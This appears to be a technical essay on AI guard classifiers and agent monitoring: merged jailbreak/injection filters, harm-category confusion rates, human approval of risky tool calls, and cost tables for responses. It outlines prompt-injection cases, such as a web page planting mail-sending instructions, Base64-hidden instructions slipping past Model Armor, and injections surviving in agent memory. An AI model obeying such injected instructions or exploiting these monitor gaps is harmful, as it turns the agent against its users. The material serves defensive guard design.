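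Model Armor's merged filter has one on/off setting and one confidence level. Google Cloud suggests starting at medium confidence, or at high for its Gemini Enterprise product to avoid false alarms. Model Armor checks each prompt and response on its own, without the conversation history, so it cannot compare a later action with what the user asked for. It also does not decode text in formats such as Base64, so an attacker could use one to hide an instruction that a capable model might decode and follow.

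### What a merged label takes away

Suppose an application sends the worker's request and the supplier's page to a merged filter in a single call, and the filter reports an attack. With only the merged label, the developer has to choose one response for both kinds of attack. Refusing denies the worker her price comparison, while cleaning pages and locking tools does not stop a user who asks for malware.

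The developer can also no longer set a stricter threshold for web pages than for users, which was the point of Meta's original two labels. In the records, a single count of "prompt attacks" combines hostile users with hostile pages.

The application can avoid much of this by scanning each piece of text separately. When the filter flags a call that contained only the supplier's page, the developer already knows the source, so the merged label does little harm. With Model Armor, a developer could probably also create one template (a saved set of filters and thresholds) for user messages and a stricter one for fetched pages. Google Cloud recommends separate templates for prompts and responses. Scanning each text separately takes more calls and careful record-keeping.

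Tracing an instruction to its source is harder once the assistant has rewritten the text. If the assistant summarises a supplier's page that contains a hidden instruction and saves the summary as a note, the instruction may survive in the note, and the assistant may retrieve it a week later as its own memory. A scan would then attribute the instruction to the assistant unless the application had recorded which page the note came from.

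Software that wraps a guard can also make attacks harder to tell apart. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives developers a common interface to many guards, and its *Taxonomy* has one category for prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions. It puts Microsoft's Prompt Shields in that category, although Prompt Shields can separate the attacks. A developer who uses only the library's category would lose that separation.

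A merged filter also has to be good at catching both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Wang and colleagues tested guards designed for jailbreaks on 203 prompt injections and rated the guards' ability to catch them as "modest at best". Those guards date from 2025 or earlier, so current merged filters may do better.

### What the developer has to decide

In all four products, the guard returns a verdict and sometimes blocks the text. Model Armor can return a verdict to block, but the service that called it has to do the blocking. The developer chooses which text to scan and identifies its source. The developer is also largely responsible for removing a page, switching off the mail tool, resuming the task and setting up a sandbox, because none of these products offers these steps as a standard response to a prompt attack.

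Microsoft Foundry's guided set-up makes some of these decisions easier because it includes questions about what the agent can do. If the agent calls outside tools, Foundry adds spotlighting and checks on what the tools return. If the agent can take consequential actions, such as sending mail, Foundry adds checks on whether its actions fit the task. Agents that write or run code get code safety controls. The developer can answer the questions before any attack arrives because they concern the agent's abilities. However, the checks on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview.

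Whether a developer gives each end user an identifier can determine how many people an error affects. OpenAI monitors API traffic to its most cyber-capable models, and according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, customers can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. With identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned. Without them, it may cut off the whole organisation. If a hostile page then made one employee's agent look like an attacker, everyone at the company could lose access to the model and would have to appeal to regain it in less than seven days.

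### Combining several verdicts

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a research framework from Oracle, uses separate detectors for hostile instructions in user messages, hostile instructions in tool results, and sensitive actions that the user's request does not support. Each detector returns yes or no with a reason. The developer maps each violation to one of three responses: send feedback to the agent so it can correct itself, pause for the user's approval, or block. If several detectors flag the same event, the most restrictive response applies.

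This design makes it hard to confuse a jailbreak with a prompt injection. The detector for tool results examines only tool results, so the guard cannot label the supplier's page as the worker's attack, provided the application records the page as a tool result. Blocking a tool result is also more useful than blocking a user's message, which amounts to a refusal, because it keeps the page away from the agent, which may still be able to finish the task another way.

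Always applying the most restrictive response is simple and predictable, but it favours security over the user's task. If one detector correctly calls for feedback and another wrongly calls for a block, the system blocks. The rule also requires ranking all the responses by strictness. Sandboxing and tool lockdown are hard to rank because a sandbox contains the supplier's script but not the mail tool, while locking only the mail tool leaves the script uncontained.

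On six benchmarks with three agent models, *MAS-Guard* reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3% compared with unguarded agents, while performance on harmless tasks stayed within the range the researchers had set. These results cover the whole framework, including its rules for communication between agents, so they do not isolate the benefit of separate detectors.

### Human approval of risky actions

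A guard can also check what the agent is about to do, whatever text led to it. *AIRGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks tool calls before they take effect. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 22% of the time without the guard, 17% when the agent only had the policy in its instructions, and 4% with the full guard. The score for useful work also fell, from 86% to 75%, so the guard probably interfered with some legitimate actions.

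When software cannot decide whether to allow an action, the usual answer is to ask a person. OpenAI tells developers whose agents do sensitive security work to compare every proposed tool call with the approved scope, deny unauthorised calls, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, and stop the action if no review is possible. LlamaFirewall can return a decision that a human must step in, but the developer has to find that person and write the question, and the application has to keep track of the answer. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a framework for checking agents as they run, runs each check separately, so the policy can use an earlier approval only if the application passes it along.

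The harm category can determine who is asked to approve a flagged action. For a prompt injection, the best person to ask is usually the user. If an assistant is about to send thirty emails to an address that appears only on a supplier's web page, the user can say at once that she never asked for this. For a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and would approve the action, so the request should go to someone else, such as a reviewer at the company.

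If the guard labels the supplier's page a jailbreak, the company's reviewer will be asked whether the worker is trying to get around the rules. The reviewer reads her request, finds an ordinary price comparison and correctly answers no. If that answer releases the paused action, the mail goes out even though nobody asked the reviewer about the page.

The opposite error is to treat a malicious user's request as an injected command. A user who wants the agent to attack someone else's server then sees a warning that a web page may have planted the command, and clicks yes to continue. *MAS-Guard* could have the same problem if a developer mapped hostile user messages to its approval step, because the user gives the approval.

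The supplier's script calls for yet another question. If the guard treats it as a possible injection, the worker may have to say whether she asked for the script to run. She did, because she wanted the spreadsheet, so she approves it. Her answer is honest, but it doesn't show whether the script steals passwords, and she probably couldn't tell from reading the code. It would be more useful to ask her whether the script may access her passwords and the network, and she could safely say no to both.

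## How often classifiers name the wrong harm

In published tests, classifiers detect harm more reliably than they name its category. Most scores don't show how often they name the wrong harm, because they either ignore the category or count wrong categories together with missed detections. In the few tests that separate these errors, classifiers chose the wrong category in about 10% to 43% of the cases they had to categorize.

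### GuardZoo and RouteGuard

Mo and colleagues compiled GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations, from nine existing datasets. About half of the conversations are unsafe, and many of those belong to several categories.

In one of the conversations, a user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains an instruction to give someone called Amy permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. GuardZoo labels this as agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. It has no category for prompt injection, so if the worker's assistant followed the instructions on the supplier's page, that would probably count mainly as an agent-safety problem.

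Mo and colleagues argue that a single model struggles to learn such different categories at once, so they also built RouteGuard, which divides the work. A router reads the conversation and lists the domains that seem relevant. Each of the five domains has an expert, a small guard model that looks only for that domain's categories:

- **Agent safety:** unsafe behaviour by agents.
- **Cybersecurity:** cyberattacks, copyright violations and sensitive information.
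- **Physical harm:** violence, weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, and abuse of children or animals.
- **Non-violent misconduct:** unethical behaviour without violence.
- **Social risks:** hate speech, controversial politics, misinformation and sexual content.

The chosen experts work independently, and RouteGuard reports every category that any of them finds. For the smart-lock conversation, the router should pick the agent, cybersecurity and non-violent experts, and each should contribute one label. If the router picks no expert, or the experts it picks find nothing, RouteGuard reports "safe".

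Under this rule, choosing the wrong category can make RouteGuard miss the harm. Each expert was trained to return nothing when the only violations belong to other domains. If the router sends a request for malware only to the expert on social risks, that expert should return nothing, and RouteGuard will pass the request as safe.

F1 measures how well a guard model names the harm category. It combines the share of the guard's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, and is high only if both are high. Macro category F1 is the average F1 over the 15 categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Qwen3Guard-8B, in the table below, is an openly available guard model.

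| Guard | Trained on GuardZoo | Test conversations | Safe/unsafe accuracy | Macro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | No | Same sources as the training data | 76.1% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Yes | Same sources as the training data | 89.0% | 70.5% |
| RouteGuard-8B | Yes | Same sources as the training data | 89.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Yes | Two held-out sources | 81.5% | 19.2% |
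| RouteGuard-8B | Yes | Two held-out sources | 87.1% | 30.4% |

Training raised Qwen3Guard's accuracy by 13 points and its category score by 44. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning GuardZoo's list of categories. An untrained guard uses its own list, so it can identify a harm correctly and still give a label that GuardZoo does not use. Without training, for example, LlamaGuard 3 (8B) judged 70.0% of conversations correctly but scored 3.9% on categories, while ShieldGemma-9B judged 63.7% correctly and scored 40.8%. Gaps this large probably depend more on how well each model's list matches GuardZoo's than on how well the models distinguish between harms. The 26.6% therefore does not reliably show how often Qwen3Guard errs when it uses its own categories.

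Splitting the work among experts helped only a little. RouteGuard scored half a point higher than the trained Qwen3Guard on familiar sources. It scored 11 points higher on held-out sources, but a trained LlamaGuard 3 came close to RouteGuard there, at 28.9%. The choice of router mattered more. With the same five experts, the best of four conventional routers reached only 59.0% on familiar sources.

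Averaging over categories may exaggerate the fall in RouteGuard's score from 71.0% to 30.4% on held-out sources. Those sources are collections of chat and moderation data, which probably contain few cases of agent misuse or copyright violation, and a category with almost no examples can lower the average a lot. When Mo and colleagues pooled all the labels instead, the score fell less, from 72.2% to 53.0%.

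Category F1 also doesn't distinguish wrong categories from missed detections. The invented guard in the confusion matrix above caught 86 of 100 harmful inputs but put 18 of those 86 in the wrong category, for a pooled category F1 of 73.1%. A guard that missed 42 of the 100 and categorized the other 58 correctly would score 73.4%, though it would need very different repairs.

The published figures give a rough lower limit on how much naming errors reduce category scores. These scores cover only the truly unsafe conversations, so false alarms on safe ones do not lower them. A guard that named every detected harm correctly should therefore score at least as well on categories as on the plain "unsafe" label, provided the conversations it missed had about as many categories as the rest. On familiar sources, RouteGuard-8B's F1 was 91.5% for the unsafe label and 72.2% for pooled categories. On that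 assumption, wrong, missing or extra categories must have lowered its score by at least 19 points. On held-out sources the scores were 66.3% and 53.0%, so naming errors lowered the score by at least 13 points, and missed detections probably explain much of the remaining gap to 100%.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and toxic text

GuardZoo cannot measure how often guards confuse a jailbreak with a prompt injection, because it has no separate label for either. Datta and Rajasekar tried to build guards that distinguish the two and do not mistake merely toxic text for an attack. They trained the guards on 120,021 examples, 75,250 of them safe, taken from public collections of attacks, automated variations on known attacks and handwritten borderline cases.

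The JavelinGuard product comes in five designs, all based on small language models that turn text into numbers for a classifier. The most elaborate design, Raudra, weights the words separately for each label and uses separate layers for each label's final decision, so it can flag a text as a jailbreak, an injection, both or neither.

Datta and Rajasekar merge the two labels for scoring, so the best available substitute for separate scores is a pair of test sets that each consist almost entirely of one kind of attack. One contains 6,690 prompts from jailbreak probes in the testing tool Garak, and the other, BIPIA, contains 67 injections hidden in other material. A version of Raudra caught nearly all of the Garak prompts and 87% of the injections. The larger version of Meta's PromptGuard 2 also did well on the Garak prompts but missed 98.5% of the injections, which fits its narrow focus on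 explicit attempts to override instructions.

However, these are detection rates, so a guard could catch every injection in BIPIA, call each one a jailbreak and get the same score as a guard that labeled them all correctly. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 guards across eight domains, has the same limit. LlamaGuard 4 caught 75.9% of unsafe cybersecurity content but only 3.8% of the content that broke rules drawn from the EU AI Act. These figures reveal a large blind spot, but they don't measure how often the guard named the wrong harm in the cases it caught.

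The evidence on toxic text is also indirect. ToxicChat contains 10,165 entries, of which 204 are jailbreaks. The same version of Raudra missed 3.4% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the other entries, or about 110, as jailbreaks. The published result does not separate toxic messages from ordinary ones. If most of the 110 were toxic, the false-alarm rate for toxic text could be much higher than 1.1%.

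### Tests that count wrong categories separately

*ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement, from a competition in which systems assign each Arabic prompt to one of seven harm categories. There is no benign option, so every error is a wrong category. The winning system chose the wrong category for 19.9% of 5,979 prompts. Systems must categorize prompts whether or not they are actually unsafe, so some prompts probably only mention a harmful topic.

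The same team also tied for first place on a separate safe-or-unsafe task, with an error rate of 1.6%. This comparison makes detection look easier than it was. In *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026) report adding 7,607 safe prompts from AraSafe, one of the two sources of the test set, to the detection system's training data. Without them, the system's macro F1 would have been 62.4% instead of 98.4%. Their system for naming the harm had no such extra data.

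The naming system did worst on bullying. It labeled only 44.3% of bullying prompts correctly and assigned most of the rest to harassment or harm to others. Khairallah and Zubiaga trace the weakness to Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, because the system did much better on bullying in all five regional dialects.

A more likely explanation is how the organisers combined their two sources. They relabelled the 476 prompts in AraSafe's illegal activities category as bullying, and used AraSafe only in the test set. A system that learned what bullying looks like from the other source would have little reason to label illegal activities as bullying. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that some label matches were inexact but say that this affected only a small number of test items. The effect could have been larger, since the winning system missed 506 of the 908 bullying prompts.

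In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 2,405 development prompts, all from the same source as the training data. It found 83% of the bullying prompts and chose the wrong category for 10.3% of all prompts. Its error rate rose to 23% on the final test set. For single-label prompts that resemble the training data, 10% is probably the better estimate.

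Fetouh and colleagues also counted which categories their system confused. The table shows the two main clusters and a result from *HINTBench* (2026) on agents.

| True category | Wrongly assigned category | How often | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Self-harm | 28 of 433 (6.5%) | Fetouh and colleagues |
| Self-harm | Harm to others | 27 of 389 (6.9%) | Fetouh and colleagues |
| Bullying | Harassment | 12 of 217 (5.5%) | Fetouh and colleagues |
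| Harassment | Bullying | 14 of 322 (4.3%) | Fetouh and colleagues |
| An agent breaks a procedure | An agent departs from its goal | About 16% | *HINTBench* |

Many systems would respond to bullying and harassment in the same way, so confusing the two may not matter much. Confusing self-harm with harm to others is more worrying, since self-harm calls for support and harm to others usually calls for a refusal. The system erred less often on adult content, putting only eight of 657 such prompts in another category.

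*HINTBench* tests whether models can find and classify the mistakes that agents make without any attacker. It scores a model once for finding a mistake and again for also naming its type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 65.6% of the mistakes but found and correctly named only 40.7%, so it gave the wrong type to about 38% of those it found. By the same calculation, the figure was 37% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. People did better but still misnamed 18%. All three models are older than the current generation, and the types describe broken constraints, not attacks, so the rates may not carry over to guards that look for jailbreaks and injections.

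Newer models still have this problem. A series of papers on a guard called AgentDoG tests whether models can name the source of a risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. In *AgentDoG* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro named the source correctly 36.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a small model trained on the categories. The paper suggests that general models do badly, even when they can tell that something is unsafe, because their training seldom covers such detailed categories.

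The source matters most for choosing between a response to the user and a response to a web page, so the 82.0% is encouraging. The best model in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) identified the source correctly 75.2% of the time, the harm 62.9% of the time, and the type of failure only 27.5% of the time. In *AgentDoG2* (November 2026), two small guards matched or beat GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash at separating safe from unsafe, but the highest average score for naming categories among the paper's five guards was 44.7%. The three papers' scores are not directly comparable, and some of the naming errors may be unsafe cases that the classifier judged safe.

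### Why guards confuse harms

Some categories share most of their vocabulary. Prompts about self-harm and about harm to others both mention weapons, injuries and violent acts, and the main difference is who gets hurt. In one ArGuard prompt, the writer wishes someone would push them in front of a speeding car and asks where to find such a person. Someone else would commit the violence, but the writer is the one in danger. To help their classifier, Fetouh and colleagues added a list of the weapons, insults, bank details and similar items in each prompt. The list does not record who the target is, and they report no comparison with a classifier that lacked it.

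Companies also define the same harm differently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, a Cisco paper, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations under six definitions of the same harm, four of them from published category lists. For hate speech, any two definitions led to different labels in at most 2% of conversations. For non-violent crime, which can include copyright infringement, drug manufacture and hacking, the figure was 21% to 59%, depending on the pair. A guard trained on one company's definition could therefore be marked wrong many times on another company's test even if it understood the conversations.

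Inputs that involve several harms also cause confusion between categories. In another ArGuard prompt, the user asks how to send a colleague threatening messages anonymously. The official label is bullying. Harassment would fit just as well, but the competition allows only one answer. People sometimes choose a single label even when the rules allow several. Berlin and Swanda examined cases where most human annotators disagreed with most of the language models. They found that the annotators had put conversations under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and left out non-violent crime. A guard trained on such labels would learn to leave out non-violent crime too.

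Guards can also add categories unrelated to the input. *ThinkGuard* (2025) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, occasionally did this, with categories such as human trafficking. WildGuard, an open guard in the same comparison, avoids this error only because it cannot name categories.

### Disagreement between annotators

The labels treated as correct are also uncertain. For the main source of the ArGuard data, annotators' agreement scores were 0.88 on whether a prompt was safe and 0.81 on its category, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are high, but they mean that even a careful person would not match every official category.

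How often annotators agree depends heavily on the category. Three of Berlin and Swanda's annotators read the same detailed definitions, which for harassment run to over 300 lines. They were still not unanimous on 30% of conversations for non-violent crime, 4% for harassment and 2% for hate speech. Three language models from different companies disagreed less often in all three categories, with disagreement on 8% of conversations for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda suggest that people cannot keep such long rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

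*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, also found that models agreed with each other more than people did. The annotators' politics affected their choices. Conservatives labelled more posts as hate speech and fewer as speculation than others did.

Three language models first labelled GuardZoo's conversations, and where they agreed, their labels went into the benchmark without human adjudication. If all three tend to put a certain kind of fraud in the wrong category, a guard that categorises it correctly will lose points.

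Even the safe-or-unsafe labels in common datasets are open to dispute. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators changed that label for 27.5% of the prompts they reviewed from WildGuardMix, one of GuardZoo's sources. The researchers had picked prompts that a strong guard got wrong, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of language models on BeaverTails, another of GuardZoo's sources, and found conflicting safety labels on 10% to 20% of samples. Mo and colleagues had good reason to relabel everything, but a guard trained or tested on the original datasets still relies on the disputed labels.

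### From test sets to live traffic

Neither these studies nor the company documents described earlier report how often a guard names the wrong harm in live traffic. The closest evidence comes from Berlin and Swanda, who ran several language models on real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. With short definitions, pairs of models disagreed about whether a conversation belonged to a category in 2 to 66 cases per 1,000. With the long definitions, the strongest models disagreed in fewer than 3 per 1,000. Most of those conversations were clearly harmless, so these low rates do not show that the models would agree on the category of a harmful one.

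Test results are also hard to apply to other settings because the mix of harms changes. Self-harm and harm to others were about equally common in the development data of Fetouh and colleagues. Of the prompts from these two categories that their system labelled as harm to others, about 7% were really about self-harm.

Suppose a companionship app receives ten times as many prompts about self-harm as about harming others, and the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. It would label about 69 of every 1,000 self-harm prompts as harm to others, and would correctly label about 81 of every 100 prompts about harming others. Ignoring the other categories, 46% of the prompts the app treated as threats to others would come from people who might hurt themselves.

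## Putting costs on each error

The 46% in the companionship app could be a serious problem or a minor one. If the app refuses to talk to people who threaten others and gives a helpline to people who might hurt themselves, then nearly half of the people it refuses need the helpline. If it sends both groups to the same trained reviewer, the confusion does little harm. A cost table captures such differences by assigning a numerical cost to each response for each true category.

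### How to make a cost table

The first step is to list the true categories, including benign. Two kinds of harm need separate rows in the cost table only if the system has a response that suits one better than the other. The second step is to list the responses the system can carry out, which don't have to match the categories. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gives a medical example in which a patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Ordering more tests doesn't correspond to either condition, just as human review doesn't correspond to any harm category.

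The third step is to write down, for each pair of category and response, what happens next. It helps to do this in words before choosing any number, because some of the costs arrive days later and are easy to forget:

- harm that still gets through, multiplied by its probability
- work that the user loses
- delay
- the reviewer's time
- wrong entries in the user's account record
- evidence that the security team never receives

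Evidence can add both costs and benefits. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (2000), in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, include the staff time spent gathering evidence for a prosecution in the cost of acting on an alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, counts a $20 benefit for refusing a fraudulent card payment, since the refusal may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest.

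The company also has to decide whose costs count. If it counted only its own, it would put a low cost on helping someone write malware, because most of the victims are strangers.

The last step is to choose a unit and fill in the numbers. Money is convenient where the harms have prices. Otherwise, the company can count a small, familiar loss as one point and compare everything else with it. Ferrer advises setting the costs with experts in the task, because the costs depend heavily on the application. Lin's *Cost-Sensitive Classification* illustrates this with a fingerprint reader. In a supermarket, turning away a genuine customer costs ten times as much as accepting an impostor. At the entrance to the CIA, accepting an impostor could be disastrous, while turning away an employee only annoys them. A guard for a coding agent and a guard for a children's tutor would likewise need different cost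 tables, even if they used the same classifier.

### An invented table for the office assistant

The numbers below are invented for an assistant like the worker's. One point equals five minutes of an office worker's time. "Harmful request" means a request from the user, and "injected instruction" means a prompt injection.

| True category | Allow | Refuse | Lock tools | Sandbox | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
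| Benign | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful request | 40 | 0 | 30 | 35 | 6 |
| Injected instruction | 60 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 6 |
| Hostile code | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 6 |

The benign row is the easiest to fill in. If the assistant refuses a harmless price comparison, the worker spends 20 minutes doing it by hand, which counts as 4 points. If the assistant only loses its tools, she still gets the text but has to send and file it herself. A sandbox makes her wait a little. Human review is worse than a refusal here because it takes the reviewer's time as well as hers.

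The 60 points for allowing an injected instruction is an average over many attacks, most of which fail. Suppose a successful theft of mail costs 1,200 points, or 100 hours of investigating, warning customers and changing passwords. If the model obeys one injection in 20, which is within the range that Khodayari and colleagues measured, the average is 60 points.

Refusing when the input is an injected instruction has a cost of 15 points, even though the mail stays in the mailbox. The worker loses her comparison (4 points). The hostile text is still in the conversation, so if one retry in ten gets past the guard, that adds a tenth of 60, or 6 points. Her account record now shows an attempted jailbreak (2 points), and the security team never hears about the page (3 points).

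The opposite mistake, locking the tools when the user has made a harmful request, costs 30. This figure is based on the assumption that text alone, such as malware code, is enough for three in four users, so three quarters of the original 40 points of harm remain. Locking the tools blocks very little of the damage from a malware request, while refusing blocks most of the damage from an injection and leaves mainly inconvenience and some later risk, so the first mistake costs twice as much as the second.

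A sandbox is slightly worse still for a harmful request, at 35, because the assistant can use it to test the malware for the user.

With hostile code, the user may run the script herself. If the assistant refuses without telling her that the script steals passwords, she may still download it from the supplier's page. If the assistant loses its tools but can still answer, it may explain how to run the script, which raises the cost from 10 to 20.

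The 25 for sandboxing an injected instruction is less satisfactory because it is an average. A sandbox doesn't restrain tools that reach real accounts. If 40% of injections use such tools, they contribute 24 points, and the slower service adds 1. But the supplier's page uses the mail tool, so its cost would be close to 60. A company whose system knows which tools are switched on could use two rows, one for assistants with access to real accounts and one for the rest. Elkan goes further with card payments and sets the cost of approving a fraudulent transaction equal to its amount.

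The cost of 6 for human review is optimistic. It allows 5 points for time and delay, as in the benign row, and 1 for the reviewer's mistakes. That is realistic only if the reviewer sees the web page as well as the worker's message and can choose any of the other responses. If the reviewer is asked only whether the worker is breaking the rules, and half the time the mail then goes out as if nobody had checked, the cost of reviewing an injected instruction would be about 35.

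### Checking the table

The zero in each harmful row marks the best response available, and the other numbers are the extra cost of choosing a worse one. The attack can still do harm when the cost is zero. For example, the supplier's page might still slant the comparison after the tools are locked.

This is legitimate because adding a constant to a whole row changes no decision, as *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates* (O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, 2008) proves. If the cost of every response to an injected instruction rose by 10 points, the cost of locking the tools would still be 15 points lower than that of refusing. Changing a single cell can matter a lot, but multiplying the whole table by a positive number changes no decision either, so the company can count in points or minutes.

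So a system doesn't need to distinguish two harm categories to choose a response if their rows differ only by a constant. If bullying is always 5 points worse than harassment whatever the system does, a guard can confuse the two without changing which response is best, though the correct label may still be useful for records.

Constants do matter when costs are added up. Elkan criticises a well-known table for bank loans that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to rejecting a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. He argues that both kinds of rejection must have the same cost, because rejecting an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is. In his example, a bank with one customer for each of the four outcomes ends up 4 units poorer, while a bank that lends to four customers who repay ends up 4 units richer.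 The difference is 8, but the table gives 6.

The bank would still make the right decision on each applicant using the loan table. A consistent table would have costs of 0 for any rejection, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. Adding 1 to both entries for good customers gives the published table, and O'Brien and colleagues' result shows that this addition changes no decision. The totals are wrong only because the two banks have different numbers of good customers. The office assistant's table has the same limitation: a company could use it to choose responses or to compare two guards on the same inputs, but not to work out how much worse a month with many attacks was than one with few.

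The company can also check whether any response can be dropped. Elkan shows that an option is never needed if another costs the same or less in every row. None of the five responses can be dropped on this basis. Human review never has the lowest cost in a row, but it never costs more than 6, which makes it useful when the system is unsure of the category. Suppose the company also considered an outside review team that takes a day to answer, at a cost of 9 for benign inputs and 10 for the rest. Using the company's own reviewers costs less in every row, so it could drop the outside team, at least until its own reviewers have more cases than they can handle.

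The table does not need to be symmetric. If the router refuses harmful requests and sandboxes hostile code, treating a harmful request as hostile code costs 35, and the reverse costs 10. If the numbers are identical in both directions, the written descriptions are worth rechecking, because people sometimes fill in a table by judging how similar two categories are instead of what happens after each mistake.

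### Costs in network intrusion detection

Researchers building software to detect network attacks worked on the same problem in the late 1990s. Some of them had started with credit card fraud, where costs are much easier to measure. Stolfo and colleagues used data from two American banks and agreed on a simple cost model with a bank representative. A missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction, and an investigation costs a fixed overhead, so it isn't worth spending ten dollars to investigate a possible one-dollar loss. The banks kept the overhead secret because thieves who knew it could keep each theft just below it. An AI company has a similar reason to keep its cost table private.

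Network attacks have no transaction amount, and the damage depends on the attack and the service it hits. Stolfo and colleagues list as an open question how an organisation should rationally set these costs.

The KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, nevertheless needed a table in 1999. Its task was to sort connections on a simulated US Air Force network into normal traffic and four kinds of attack. A probe scans for weaknesses, and a denial-of-service (DOS) attack makes a service unavailable. In a user-to-root (U2R) attack, someone with an ordinary account gains full control of the machine, and in a remote-to-local (R2L) attack an outsider gains access to it. Elkan (1999), in *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest*, published these costs:

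| True category | Assigned normal | Assigned probe | Assigned any other wrong category | Assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | (correct) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probe | 1 | (correct) | 2 | 0 |
| DOS attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| U2R attack | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R2L attack | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The table assigned a cost to confusing one attack with another, which a plain detection score would have left out. But Elkan gives no reason for any of the values, and neither does the official task description, the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*. It seems sensible that missing a probe has a low cost, and that a false alarm reporting only a probe has a lower cost than one reporting a break-in. It is harder to explain why nearly every confusion between attacks has a cost of exactly 2.

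*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2000) comes closest to a rationale for the contest's cost table. It is from the research group that helped supply the contest data, but its numbers don't support the table. It rates the damage from gaining full control of a machine at 100 and from an R2L attack at 50, whereas the contest penalized missing a U2R attack (3) less than missing an R2L attack (4).

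Lee and colleagues also calculate the cost of a wrong category, as the cost of responding to the attack the system reports plus some share of the damage from the real one. In their experiments they assumed the worst case, that the wrong response prevents none of the damage. Suppose a local user takes full control of a machine and the system classifies this as a DOS attack that crashes the machine. Responding to the supposed DOS attack costs 10 and the real damage is 100, for a total of 110. Missing the attack would have cost 100, and responding correctly only 40.

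If the system mistakes the same attack for a simple probe, it only logs the event, because responding to a probe costs 5 and would prevent only 2 points of damage. The total cost is 100, the same as if the system had missed the attack. In the contest's table, however, confusing a U2R attack with either a DOS attack or a probe costs 2, which is less than the 3 for missing it. The contest's ranking of these errors could still be right if any alarm brings in a person who then finds the real problem, but the contest based its costs only on the labels, without considering the response.

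The costs assigned to wrong categories had little effect on the scores. The winning entry's errors on 311,029 connections had a total cost of 72,500, or 0.2331 per connection. The following breakdown of that total is calculated from the entry's confusion matrix.

| Error | Number | Total cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 20,505 | 69,721 | 96.2% |
| Wrong category | 1,844 | 2,360 | 3.3% |
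| False alarm | 331 | 419 | 0.6% |

Missed R2L attacks made up 80% of the cost. R2L attacks were 5.2% of the test data but only 0.23% of the training data, and many in the test data were of types absent from the training data. If the winner had correctly named every attack it caught, its average cost would have fallen only to about 0.226. That improvement is still roughly as large as the gap between first and fourth place, so the costs assigned to errors could have decided a close contest.

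Under these costs, even a program that labelled every connection a DOS attack would have averaged about 0.52, better than the last-placed entry's 0.94, because most of the connections really were DOS attacks. (Elkan gives the 0.52 for labelling everything a probe, but by his own figures that would have cost about 1.04.) On a real network, a system that acted on that label would have cut off every legitimate user, yet each of those errors would have added only 2 to the total cost.

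Later criticism mostly concerned the data. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, points out that nobody had checked whether the simulated traffic resembled a real network. Almost all normal packets also differed from malicious ones in a technical field unrelated to the attacks, so a trivial program could separate them. Brugger urged researchers to stop using the data, but *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification* (2017) still used it with the contest's costs. Most of the methods it compared had similar costs.

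Even a good cost table can only help if the probabilities used with it are reasonably accurate. In *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008) tested four models with and without the contest's costs. In the best case, using the costs to choose labels cut the average cost by 16%, from 0.0845 to 0.0710, on test data without new types of attack. For naive Bayes, a simple model, using them raised the cost on the full test data from 0.38 to 0.54. The researchers suggest that this model failed because it wrongly treats the features of a connection as independent, which tends to produce bad probabilities.

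### Whether all harms can share a unit

The office assistant's table covers only moderate harms. Suppose the company adds a row for requests that would help someone build a biological weapon. The company then needs to assign a cost to allowing such a request, using the same points it uses for a worker's lost time.

Lee and colleagues report a long-standing objection from the risk-analysis literature that trying to quantify every factor usually misleads, because some factors can't be reduced to dollars or any other common unit. On this view, it is better to judge only their relative size. The objection is stronger for catastrophes. Many people would say that no number of price comparisons makes up for a death, and the people who lose the comparisons are not the ones who would die.

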